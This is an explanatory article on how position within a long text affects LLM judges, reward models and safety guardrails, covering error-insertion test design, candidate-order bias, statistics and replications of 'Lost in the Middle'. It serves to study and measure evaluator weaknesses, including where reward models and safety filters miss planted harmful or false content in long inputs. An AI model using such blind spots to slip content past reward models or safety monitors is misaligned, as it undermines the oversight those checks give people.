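# Position effects when LLM judges read long texts

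## What is an LLM judge, and how can one tell whether it reads every part of a text?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) used to score, compare or check texts, very often ones written by another model. Developers use LLM judges to rank new models, select training data, and check documents before a person sees them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on the practice, lists its two main benefits as scale and the judge's ability to explain its score.

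The texts that LLM judges grade have grown longer. When a judge gives a 6,000-word report 8 out of 10, the score covers the whole report but doesn't show whether a false figure on page nine could have lowered it. The middle of a text is a particular concern because older language models retrieved facts worst from the middle of long inputs, though newer models have largely overcome this weakness on simple retrieval tests, according to *TimeStampEval* (2025).

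A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words (a thousand tokens of English make roughly 750 words). The context window is the largest amount of text the model can take in at once, and it has to hold the instructions, the text under review and the judge's own reply. For each token, an operation called attention computes weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to what the model computes next. These weights can be very uneven, so a text can easily fit in the window while some of its paragraphs contribute almost nothing to the verdict. One can test whether a judge "reads" every part by putting the same error at different places in the text and checking whether it changes the verdict about equally each time.

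### Kinds of judge

In the simplest setup, an LLM judge reads one text and gives it a score. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, had four models grade 224 high-school mathematics answers this way. Each judge received the problem, a reference solution with a marking scheme, and the student's work, and returned a score with its reasoning. Other judges compare two or more answers to the same question and pick the best one, which avoids having to define what a score of 7 means.

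A judge can also work as a proofreader. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave models financial documents, most of them Chinese, with about four planted errors each, and asked them to extract the faulty sentences. An answer counted as a hit only if the extracted sentence matched or contained the faulty one and the model named the right type of error. A cruder version of the task asks only whether the text contains an error.

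Reward models produce scores used to train another model or choose among its outputs. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares the two common designs. A classifier reward model has a scoring layer on top of a language model and outputs only a number. A generative judge writes its verdict as text, and it can also serve as a reward model by scoring responses one at a time or selecting the best from a set.

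In those tests the generative models often gave different responses the same score, and the benchmark counts a tie as a failure. Claude Opus 4 identified the best response 74.4% of the time when it saw all the candidates together and 58.9% when it scored them one at a time. GPT-4o fell from 60.9% to 41.1%. Ties also complicate position tests, because a judge that scores in whole points can react to an error without changing its score.

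### Order of answers and place within an answer

"Position bias" in this literature usually means candidate-order bias, a judge's preference for the answer shown first or second in a comparison. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. One candidate answer is "5050", and the other writes out the formula and gets the same result. The experimenter asks for a verdict, swaps the two answers, and asks again. A judge that picks whichever answer comes second both times is reacting to the order.

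A within-text position effect occurs when the location of something in a text, such as an error, changes the judge's verdict. It can occur even when the judge scores a single text, with no second candidate for comparison. Suppose a report contains one false figure. The judge might give the report 6 out of 10 when the sentence with the figure is in the opening paragraph, but 8 when the same sentence is halfway through.

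Researchers have studied candidate-order bias far more. Shi and colleagues ran the swap test on 15 judges and collected more than 150,000 verdicts. Their main measure, position consistency, is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the same answer after the swap. On MT-Bench, a set of questions covering eight kinds of task, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both reached 0.82, while Claude 3 Haiku reached only 0.57. Random variation does not explain the inconsistency, since GPT-4 gave its most frequent verdict 97% of the time when they repeated identical prompts. Consistency rose as the quality gap between the answers widened, and answer length made little difference.

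More recent judges still have this problem. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, audited 21 judges and found two, both in production use, that repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but had a severe order bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons. It chose the second-shown answer both times in 794 of these and the first-shown answer both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such comparisons and a much milder lean.

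The same model can also favour different positions in different studies. GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the second answer in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it chose the first answer shown in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions.

None of this shows whether a judge neglects the middle of a text. The swap test leaves a false sentence in the same paragraph of the same answer, so a judge could pass it perfectly and still overlook everything between the introduction and the conclusion. When the judge being tested compares two answers, the effect of answer order mixes with the effect of position within a text, because swapping two 4,000-token answers also moves the error by about 4,000 tokens within the prompt. Measuring the within-text effect then requires running both orders and averaging the results.

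### Missing an error and giving it little weight

An LLM judge may give a flawed text a high score because it didn't detect the flaw, or because it detected the flaw but deducted very little. Mao and colleagues give a clear example of the second case. A student simplified a trigonometric function wrongly in the second line, so the rest of the solution concerned the wrong function. Gemini 3 Pro called this a "Major Error" in its rationale but awarded 11 points out of 14, while the expert graders awarded 2. The model's score was high because it gave credit for later steps that followed logically from the mistake.

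Earlier work with planted errors also found that a judge's explanation sometimes mentioned an error that its score did not reflect. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) counted these errors separately. Small deductions were also common. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 9 out of 10 to 48 of 84 long answers with a planted inconsistency.

The remedy for a position effect depends on its cause. If a judge misses errors in the middle of a text, it needs a better way of covering the text. If it finds them but gives them little weight, or penalizes errors at the start more heavily, the fault lies in how it turns findings into a score. A classifier reward model returns only a number, so its output can't distinguish these cases. A generative judge also states a reason, which one can check.

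*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) counts a judge's rationale as correct only if it names the planted error. A general remark that one answer is more accurate doesn't count, nor does a complaint about something else. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) apply a similar rule to answers that cite outdated technical standards. Their judges pick a reason from a closed list, and get credit for catching the error only if they pick the reason that a newer document has replaced the cited one.

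### Building an error-insertion test

The standard way to look for a position effect within a text is error insertion, which means placing a known error at a chosen point and seeing whether the judge reacts. Huang and colleagues built a test of this kind for reward models.

The test begins with texts that are as clean as possible. The researchers drew 100 instructions from their benchmark and had Gemini 2.5 write responses to each at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, extending any that came out short. They left out mathematical reasoning because a sentence inserted in the middle of a derivation would break the logic of everything after it.

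Huang and colleagues then inserted an error, either a false statement that GPT-4o wrote to fit the surrounding passage or a harmful phrase from an existing set. For each error, they also made a matched control by inserting a similar but true or harmless sentence at the same point in the same text. (Some studies leave the control text unchanged.) Without a matched control, a judge could do well merely by reacting to any sentence that interrupts the flow.

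The insertion points ran evenly through each response, one for every 1,000 tokens, so a 1,000-token response had one and an 8,000-token response had eight. That makes 36 points per instruction across the eight lengths, and with 100 instructions and two sorts of error it gives the 7,200 pairs they report. Finally the judge delivers its verdict on both members of each pair, and the experimenter tabulates how often it prefers the clean one, separately for each combination of length and position. (The two models they tested had different weak spots, GPT-4o in the middle and a classifier everywhere but towards the end.)

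A little notation helps in comparing such tests. Let $p$ be the position of the error as a fraction of the text, so that 0 is the start, 0.5 the middle and 1 the end. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same scale for questions about long computer programs. The detection rate at $p$ is

$$d(p) = \frac{\text{errors at } p \text{ that the judge reports or acts on}}{\text{all errors inserted at } p}.$$

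The meaning of "acts on" depends on the judge's task. A proofreading judge must list the error. A comparing judge must prefer the control, which it would do 50% of the time by guessing between two candidates, or 25% of the time with four. A $d(p)$ of 0.6 is therefore respectable for a proofreading judge but poor for one comparing two candidates.

For judges that give scores, one can also measure the penalty, which is the average score of the controls at $p$ minus the average score of the texts with the error at $p$. Detection can be the same across the text while the penalty varies with position, as one would expect if the judge finds every error but treats early ones as more serious.

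The middle deficit condenses the question about the middle into one number:

$$\text{middle deficit} = \frac{d(\text{start}) + d(\text{end})}{2} - d(\text{middle}).$$

A judge that detects 60% of errors at the start of a text, 50% in the middle and 60% at the end has a middle deficit of 10 points. A judge that detects 40%, 55% and 70% has a middle deficit of zero, yet it misses errors twice as often at the start as at the end. This greater sensitivity to the end of the text is called recency, and greater sensitivity to the start is called primacy. Reporting only the middle deficit hides both, so a study should also report the detection rate for each position.

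### What can pass for a position effect

Suppose a test does find lower detection in the middle. Several things other than position could have produced it.

How obvious and how important an error is can depend on where it appears. Reports tend to put their main claims at the beginning and the end, so a wrong total in the opening summary conflicts with far more of the document than a wrong subtotal in section six. A judge that deducts more for the opening error may be right to do so. Inserting errors deliberately reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In Huang and colleagues' test, the false statements were drawn from the immediate context, so the one 10% of the way through a response is different from the one at 50%. Their stock of harmful phrases is better in this respect, though such a phrase probably stands out anywhere in most articles. An error can't reveal a position effect if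 every judge catches it everywhere or if no judge ever catches it.

Some errors have two positions. In an example from He and colleagues, passenger traffic growth is 10.9% in a report's text but 5.7% in a later table. Neither passage looks wrong alone. To make their benchmark harder, they sometimes joined paragraphs from far apart in a document, even the first and the last, and planted contradictions between them. These errors are realistic and test a reviewer well, but they have no single value of $p$, and a judge might miss them because of the distance between the passages. For a position test, it is safer to use an error that is visible in a single sentence, such as the date "February 30, 2025", which is also their example. Otherwise the experimenter should record both positions and the distance between them.

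Text length can be more misleading, because it can make a judge seem to miss more errors in the middle even when position has no effect. Detection usually falls as texts get longer. In He and colleagues' benchmark, F1 scores, which combine missed errors with false reports, dropped from about 40% for documents of 2,500 words to 17% for documents of 50,000. A judge might find 80% of errors in short texts and 40% in long ones, regardless of where the errors are. If short texts contribute half the errors at the start but only a quarter of those in the middle, the pooled detection rates are 60% at the start and 50% in the middle. This ten-point gap is due entirely to length, and comparing positions only among texts of the same length removes it.

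### False alarms and the clinical notes

A judge that labels every text faulty has a detection rate of 100% at every position and a middle deficit of zero, so it looks ideal on the measures above.

Real models come close to this. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 models on pairs of medical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. The notes in a pair describe the same case and differ in one sentence. For example, one note might name the wrong bacterium as the cause of an infection and the other the right one. The model received each note alone, quoted the passage it considered wrong, if any, and answered yes or no on whether the note contained an error. On average, 13 of the 15 models judged both notes correctly in less than 25% of pairs, the rate expected from coin-flipping.

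For example, Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google, flagged 94.2% of the erroneous notes, the highest rate of all 15 models, but cleared only 7.2% of the correct ones. It got both notes right in 4.6% of pairs. A test on erroneous notes alone would have ranked it first. F1, the usual summary score, would not have made the problem much clearer, because a program that always answers "error" on a balanced set has an F1 of two thirds without getting any pair right. Instructing the models to be cautious did not fix the problem either, and some went from flagging too many notes to flagging too few.

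Pointing to the faulty sentence is weak evidence that a judge has recognised what is wrong with it. On the main English test set, Zhang and Beheshti looked at pairs in which a model had flagged both the erroneous note and the correct one. In roughly 70% of these pairs, the model quoted the faulty sentence in the erroneous note, compared with 12.6% for a sentence picked at random. But in 38% of them, it also quoted the corresponding sentence in the correct note and called that an error. These were open models of modest size. GPT-5 mini, the only proprietary model tested, got 42.3% of the English pairs right, so stronger judges probably do better. The correct notes are still needed as a control to show whether they do.

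A judge's false-alarm rate can vary with position, just as its detection rate can, so a position test should compare the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate at each position. Suppose a judge flags 70% of the errors at the start of a text and 50% of those in the middle, and also flags 30% of the harmless control sentences at the start and 10% of those in the middle. The difference between errors and controls is 40 points in both places. The judge is more inclined to flag sentences at the start but no better at telling errors from harmless sentences there, though the detection rates alone would suggest that it neglects the middle.

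How closely the control should resemble the error depends on which shortcut the test is meant to rule out. Shah and colleagues pair each answer that cites a replaced standard with the same answer to a question about an earlier date, when the standard was still in force. In their pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation, whichever date the question was about, so it would have passed any test that lacked this control.

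### How many texts it takes

Even a clean design can mislead if it is small. Take an invented test with 200 texts that carry an error at the start and another 200 that carry one in the middle. The judge detects 120 of the errors at the start (60%) and 100 of those in the middle (50%). The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.049,$$

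or about 5 points. The gap of 10 points is thus two standard errors wide, and the usual 95% interval runs from just above zero to almost 20. That is barely distinguishable from chance. It gets worse if the experimenter tried five positions and is now pointing at the largest gap: with five positions there are ten pairs to compare, and a judge with no position effect at all would produce a gap this large somewhere roughly one time in four.

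Much of the noise comes from the texts. Some are dense and some are plain, some errors are subtle and some are silly, and with separate texts at each position these differences do not cancel. They do cancel if the experimenter takes one text and one error and moves the error. Say the same 200 texts each go to the judge twice, once with the error at the start and once with it in the middle, and the totals come out as before:

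| | Detected in the middle | Missed in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected at the start** | 90 | 30 |
| **Missed at the start** | 10 | 70 |

The judge still detects 120 errors at the start and 100 in the middle. In 160 of the texts, moving the error made no difference to whether the judge detected it, so only the other 40 are evidence of a position effect. Chance alone would split those 40 about evenly, but the judge detected the error only at the start in 30 of them and only in the middle in 10. The standard error of the difference falls to about 3 points, so the 10-point gap is now more than three standard errors wide. To reach that precision with separate texts, the experimenter would need more than 500 at each position. The gain in precision depends on the outcomes at the two positions being correlated, as they are here. If they were independent, the standard error would be 5 points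 again.

The larger benefit of moving the same error is that its content and the length of the text don't change, so neither can explain the gap. The error's surroundings do change, so the sentence must make equal sense in every place, and the harmless control must move with it. The experimenter should also repeat each verdict a few times. In the swap tests of Shi and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku gave its most frequent verdict on identical prompts only 89% of the time. With a judge like that, the verdicts on some of the 40 decisive texts would have changed even if the error had stayed in place.

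All this control makes the test less realistic. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, argue that artificial mistakes cannot show how well a model detects errors in realistic settings. They collected 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 and had experts mark the naturally occurring mistakes, which took 90 hours even though the responses averaged fewer than 170 tokens. Doing the same for 8,000-token texts would take far more work. Researchers who use natural errors also have to accept them where they occur, along with anything about those places that makes an error easier to see or more serious.

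## Do language models still lose information in the middle of long inputs?

The concern that models miss information in the middle of a text comes from research on question answering. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave language models a question and several short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Models tended to do best when it came first or last. Today's large models do almost equally well on this test at every position. On other tests, performance still varies widely with position, but none of those tests involves judging a text.

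### The original experiments

The questions were 2,655 real Google searches. For each one, Liu and colleagues took the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer. They then used a search system to find the most relevant passages that didn't contain the answer, so that these distractors would look plausible. Every passage had at most 100 tokens, and an input with 20 passages had about 3,000 tokens. A response counted as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it.

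The table gives the accuracy of each model in *Lost in the Middle* with 20 passages, by the position of the passage that contains the answer. The last column gives each model's accuracy from memory, with no passages.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% |
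| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The paper is known for the U-shaped accuracy curve of GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Its accuracy falls by 22 points when the passage with the answer moves from the first position to the tenth, and partly recovers by the last. At the tenth position, the model is less accurate than it is without any passages, so the 19 distractors lower its accuracy more than the right passage raises it. The other three models are more accurate with the passages than without them, wherever the answer appears.

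If the tenth passage counts as the middle, the middle deficit is 15.7 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 3.2 for Claude-1.3. It is 6.5 for LongChat-13B, but that model did well at the start and about equally poorly everywhere else, so its curve isn't U-shaped.

A second task removed natural language. The model received a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and, given one identifier, had to return the other in its pair. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect at every length, while a longer-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position in the list of 300 pairs.

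In both tasks the question came after the material. When Liu and colleagues gave the identifier to look up both before and after the list, every model scored nearly perfectly. The same change made hardly any difference in the Wikipedia task.

### Newer models on the same test

Li, Li and colleagues repeated the 20-passage test in four languages, with 500 questions in each (*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, 2026). In English, the gap between a model's scores at its best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model they tried. DeepSeek-V4's gap was 6.2 points in Arabic, so a small gap in English doesn't guarantee a small gap in other languages.

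Most of the curves still had a shallow U shape. A gap of two percentage points is only about ten questions in 500, so chance could easily produce it in any one model. Chance is less likely to give most of the models the same shape.

Some of the improvement since 2023 may come from an easier test. Li and colleagues picked their distractors at random, and a model can often pick out the right passage from random ones by the words it shares with the question. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because when Liu and colleagues tried random distractors, the models became more accurate overall but their accuracy still varied with the passage's position.

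The effect of position also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of long documents, accuracy was lowest in the middle on tasks about single words and whole paragraphs, but most models did best in the middle when they had to put a missing sentence back in its place. *MGAL* attributes this peak to surface clues such as repeated words and simple connectives, and warns against taking it as a sign of good comprehension.

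### How full the context window is

By 2025, studies disagreed about the U-shape. Those with inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens had found it, but some with much longer inputs had not. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) suspected that the effect depended mainly on the share of the context window that an input fills.

The researchers tested six open models, with context windows of between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, on four sets of 100 small puzzles. In one puzzle, Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. Retrieval questions are about something the text states outright, such as whether Julie is younger than Julian. Reasoning questions, such as whether Samantha is younger than Julian, require combining both statements. The researchers put each puzzle at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text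 and varied the total length in seven steps, from 6% of the model's window to all of it.

They measured the U by adding the start's lead over the middle to the end's lead over the middle, and scored it as zero unless both leads were positive. A nonzero score is exactly twice the middle deficit. LongChat-13B in the table above would score zero, because it did slightly worse at the last position than at the tenth.

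On average, the U was strongest when the input filled up to half the window, peaking at about 25% full for reasoning and 38% for retrieval. In fuller windows, the advantage of the start collapsed while the advantage of the end held. With its window completely full, Llama-3-70B did best on reasoning questions when the puzzle was at the end and worst when it was at the start. Accuracy then depended mainly on how close the puzzle was to the end. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) likewise describes the end as usually stronger than the start in large models reading natural text, though it reports one case of the reverse.

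If the same pattern holds for judges, the part of a text that a judge is most likely to miss depends on the size of the judge's context window. An 8,000-token report fills an 8,000-token window, so the judge would be most likely to miss information at the beginning. The same report takes up only about 6% of a 128,000-token window, and there the judge would be most likely to miss information in the middle. In a million-token window, the report takes up less than 1%, a smaller share than any that Veseli and colleagues tested.

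Llama-3.1-70B got 76% of the reasoning questions right when it had answered the matching retrieval question correctly, and 42% when it had not. (Guessing would give 50%, since all the questions were yes-or-no.) When models answered the retrieval question correctly, their reasoning accuracy varied much less with position, and for some models hardly at all. Most of the position effect therefore seems to come from difficulty finding the relevant sentence rather than using it.

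### A maths problem among other maths problems

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, moved the question itself. They placed a school maths problem in 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of filler, either in the middle or at the very end, and gave nine models 50 problems per condition. The filler was other maths problems with worked solutions, maths problems without solutions, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news. These are the results at 64,000 tokens for the two kinds of mathematical filler:

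| Model | Solved filler, problem at end | Solved filler, problem in middle | Unsolved filler, problem at end | Unsolved filler, problem in middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94% | 0% | 92% | 4% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 8% | 98% | 4% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% | 84% | 30% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% | 56% | 82% | 34% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% | 100% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 76% |
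| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% | 100% | 82% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98% | 92% | 96% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% | 98% | 64% |

With solved filler, three of the four newest models (GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6) did almost equally well at both positions. With unsolved filler, every model lost at least 18 points in the middle. Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary prose as filler only on the five older models. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi k2.5 scored within two points as well in the middle as at the end, while Qwen 2.5-7B dropped from 90% to 58%.

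The neighbouring text matters a great deal. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% at the end. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the matches at the end to coincidence between small whole numbers. The clearest case is Qwen 2.5-7B with 8,000 tokens of solved filler, where all the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to the last filler problem, as if the model had responded to whatever came last. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, with unsolved filler, the effect may be interference from competing questions.

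They then checked that the models could still solve the problems, using 8,000 tokens of whichever filler had hurt each model most. With a second copy of the problem added at the end, all nine models came within four points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. Adding the second copy in the middle had mixed results. Kimi k2.5 rose from 40% to 92%, but Qwen 2.5-7B stayed at 4%.

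With 64,000 tokens of solved filler, the copy of the problem at the end restored the performance of MiMo-v2-Flash and Kimi k2.5 almost completely, but left Qwen 2.5-7B 10 points short and GLM-4.7-FlashX 12 points short. The extra copy both repeats the problem and makes it more recent, so its success doesn't explain why the model failed when the problem was only in the middle. Zhang and colleagues present it as a diagnostic check, not a remedy. It would be hard to use as a remedy for a judge, since nobody knows beforehand which sentence to repeat.

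Only the large gaps in this study are reliable. With 50 problems, the 95% interval around a score near 50% is about 14 points either way, and DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 76% to 90% in a repeat with a different random seed. The researchers also never put the problem at the start, so the gaps could reflect either a weakness in the middle or a general advantage for text at the end, as Veseli and colleagues found when the input filled the context window. A judge's instructions normally come before or after the text under review, so they don't fall in the middle of the prompt.

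### Scores for the newest models

AI companies now report long-context ability mainly with MRCR, a harder retrieval test. The model reads a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, and must reproduce one particular reply (*Distractor-Aware Truncation*, 2026). The eight-needle version has eight identical requests.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the company's eight-needle test with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% with inputs of 512,000 to a million, according to figures relayed by the programmer Simon Willison. On Google DeepMind's version of the test, the model card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives an average of 97.0% at 128,000 tokens. The earlier *Gemini 3.6 Flash* scored 91.8% at that length and 54.0% at a million. Anthropic says in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that its model stays focused across millions of tokens, and gives the example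 of a card game in which the model could keep notes in files.

All of these scores are for a given length of input, with no separate figures for the start, middle and end. A score near 100% still leaves little room for a position effect. Suppose the requested replies are spread evenly through the input. An average of 96.3% then means that the middle third scores at least

$$100\% - 3 \times 3.7\% = 88.9\%,$$

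even if every loss falls there. An average of 54% sets no such useful limit, since the middle could be far worse than the ends or no worse at all.

Some companies publish less about long-context performance. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues looked for seven families of long-context benchmarks on the official pages for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. None of the seven appeared in the main results tables, which prominently featured coding and agent tests.

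### Answering a question and searching for errors

A question gives the model some idea of what the answer will look like. If a user asks when a bridge opened, the model can look for a passage that mentions a bridge and a date. An instruction such as "Find any errors in this report" doesn't tell the model what to look for in the text. A sentence with the wrong opening year looks much like the sentences around it until the model compares it with another passage or with what it learned in training.

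The random-identifier task suggests how much such a description can help. Including the wanted identifier before the list raised the worst-case score from 45.6% to 100%. A judge's instructions can also come before the text, but they can't specify an error that nobody has found yet. It is uncertain how well this comparison applies, because stating the question early helped so little on the Wikipedia task.

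The two tasks also differ in whether a model gets a sign that it has missed something. A model answering a question needs only one passage or a few, and if it hasn't found them, it lacks an answer and must keep looking to find one. A judge has to check every sentence and gets no sign when it misses one. If it fails to catch the wrong year, it can still produce a complete and plausible verdict, perhaps based on the general quality of the writing. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 56.1% without any passages, so a respectable result doesn't prove that a model used the text.

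This suggests that judges could have a larger middle deficit than question-answering tests show, but there are also reasons to expect a smaller one. The distractors in Liu and colleagues' test competed with the right passage, and most of the wrong answers to middle problems in Zhang and colleagues' test matched the answers to neighbouring problems. An error in an ordinary report has less text around it that could be confused with it, and it may stand out because it seems strange. Most texts that judges grade also fill only a small part of a modern context window.

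A model that retrieves information poorly from the middle of an input may still be influenced by what is there. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* warns against inferring that a model doesn't use the middle just because it has trouble using it. For example, a judge could respond to the style and argument of a report's central pages but overlook a false date there.

An experimenter could compare retrieval with judging by planting the wrong opening year for a bridge at a different place in each version of a report. For each version, the experimenter would ask the model in one prompt what opening year the report gives, and in another to list any factual errors. If the model could quote the year from every position but flagged it as wrong mainly near the start and end, it would be worse at judging material in the middle, and a retrieval test would not detect this.

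## Do reward models and comparing judges miss errors in the middle of a response?

Some reward models and comparing judges do miss errors in the middle of a response. In the most direct test, by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o was less accurate when the error was in the middle of a response than when it was near either end. A classifier reward model did best when the error was near the end. A later, larger study found that safety filters also did worse in the middle of a text, but when they checked a chatbot's replies, they did best at the start.

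### One error in each pair

Huang and colleagues call their error-insertion experiment a needle-in-a-haystack test. The inserted error is the needle, and the judge passes if it prefers the matched control.

The paper's rule of one insertion per 1,000 tokens could mean that an 8,000-token response contains eight errors at once, or that it appears in eight versions with one error each. The first reading would give every length the same density of errors, as the paper says it intends, but would produce only 1,600 pairs. The paper's total of 7,200 pairs fits the second reading.

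On this reading, the error makes up a smaller share of a longer response, so any effect of length is also an effect of dilution. The shortest responses can't show whether errors are harder to detect in the middle, because comparing the middle with the ends requires three insertion points and therefore at least 3,000 tokens.

Each combination of length and position has 100 pairs for each type of error. If a judge gets 80 of them right, the 95% interval is about 8 percentage points either way. A low score at a single combination could easily be chance, so only a pattern that recurs across lengths is meaningful evidence of a position effect.

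### GPT-4o and the Skywork classifier

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o did relatively well on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally did worse on longer ones. It was more accurate on errors at the beginning or end than in the middle. The classifier was Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a small open model. Length affected it less than it affected GPT-4o, but the position of the error affected it strongly, and it was most accurate on errors towards the end.

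In their discussion, Huang and colleagues give the direction of these differences but not their size. If the classifier's accuracy rises steadily from start to end, position has a strong effect but the middle deficit is zero.

The classifier's results may stay steady across lengths partly because the test counts any difference in the right direction as a success. If the classifier gives the clean response 12.40 and the faulty one 12.37, it succeeds. The two responses are otherwise identical, so even a very small deduction for one false sentence can decide the comparison. In practice, a reward model usually compares responses that differ throughout, where a deduction of 0.03 would hardly matter. The classifier's good results near the end therefore show that it lowers the score for errors there, but not that it lowers it by much.

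GPT-4o had written the false statements itself, so it presumably had the information to recognise most of them as false. It probably overlooked the ones in the middle.

The position of an error in its response isn't the only position that might matter to GPT-4o. The description of the test doesn't specify whether GPT-4o saw both responses in one prompt or scored them separately. If it saw them together, the end of the first response was in the middle of the prompt. Let $u(x)$ be the detection rate for an error a fraction $x$ of the way through both responses laid end to end, and suppose the experimenter runs both orders and averages the results. The detection rate for an error at position $p$ within its own response is then

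$$d(p) = \frac{1}{2}\left[u\left(\frac{p}{2}\right) + u\left(\frac{1+p}{2}\right)\right].$$

A smooth U-shaped curve, $u(x) = 60\% + 30\% \times (2x-1)^2$, is 90% at both ends of the prompt and 60% in its centre. It gives 75% for errors at the start or end of a response and 67.5% for errors in its middle, so a 30-point dip across the prompt becomes a middle deficit of only 7.5 points within the responses. The errors' positions in the prompt could therefore fully account for a comparing judge's middle deficit of 5 points, but they are unlikely to fully explain one of 20 points.

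Two models are limited evidence for a general difference between generative judges and classifiers. GPT-4o was also a fairly weak judge. It came last of six proprietary models at picking the best response in the main benchmark, about 14 points behind GPT-4.1. Skywork has since released a second series of reward models. The errors were artificial, so the results may not carry over to natural mistakes.

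### Why the classifier might favour the end

Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned from its training data to give more weight to the later part of any input. A classifier reward model learns from pairs of inputs, each an instruction followed by a response. Both inputs in a pair share the same instruction, so they differ only in the response, which comes later.

The needle test doesn't check this explanation. Shared instructions would explain why a classifier neglects the instruction, but the test varied the error's position within the response. A 100-token instruction is only slightly more than 1% of an input with an 8,000-token response. The explanation only works if the classifier learned to discount the first part of any input, regardless of its content, perhaps because instructions made up a large share of its much shorter training examples.

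In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues divided 30,000 training pairs into four groups by length and trained both classifier and generative reward models on each group. The classifiers did about equally well on the main benchmark whichever group they were trained on, while the generative models tended to do better after training on longer texts. This is consistent with the needle test, where the classifier performed steadily across lengths. The experiment doesn't show whether an error's position matters, because the main benchmark doesn't control where the flaws are.

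Most reward models are built on language models in which each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Zang (2025) argues in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* that this architecture makes a classifier focus too much on the end of its input.

Zang trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with a preferred and a rejected reply. He divided each test sequence, prompt and reply together, into ten equal parts and hid these parts cumulatively, starting from the front. Accuracy stayed stable at first and dropped sharply only after he had hidden 80% of the sequence. The model's attention grew fairly steadily along the sequences it classified correctly, but jumped in the late parts of those it got wrong.

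The masking result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hidden text includes the prompt, which both replies share. If the prompt fills 70% of a sequence, hiding the first 70% removes nothing that distinguishes the two replies, so accuracy could stay high even if the model gave equal weight to every word of the reply. One would also expect this result if the model had learned from its training data to favour later text.

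An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by training a classifier on pairs of responses that differ only in their first half. The preference for the end should weaken or reverse if the training data cause it, and remain if one-directional attention does.

### Safety filters

The closest thing to a replication on newer models is a study of guardrails, which are models that label a user's message or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 of them. The researchers took harmful and harmless passages from 17 existing test sets and surrounded each with Wikipedia text screened for unsafe content. They placed the passage 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the way through a text of 256 to 32,768 words. Each guardrail judged one text at a time instead of comparing two versions.

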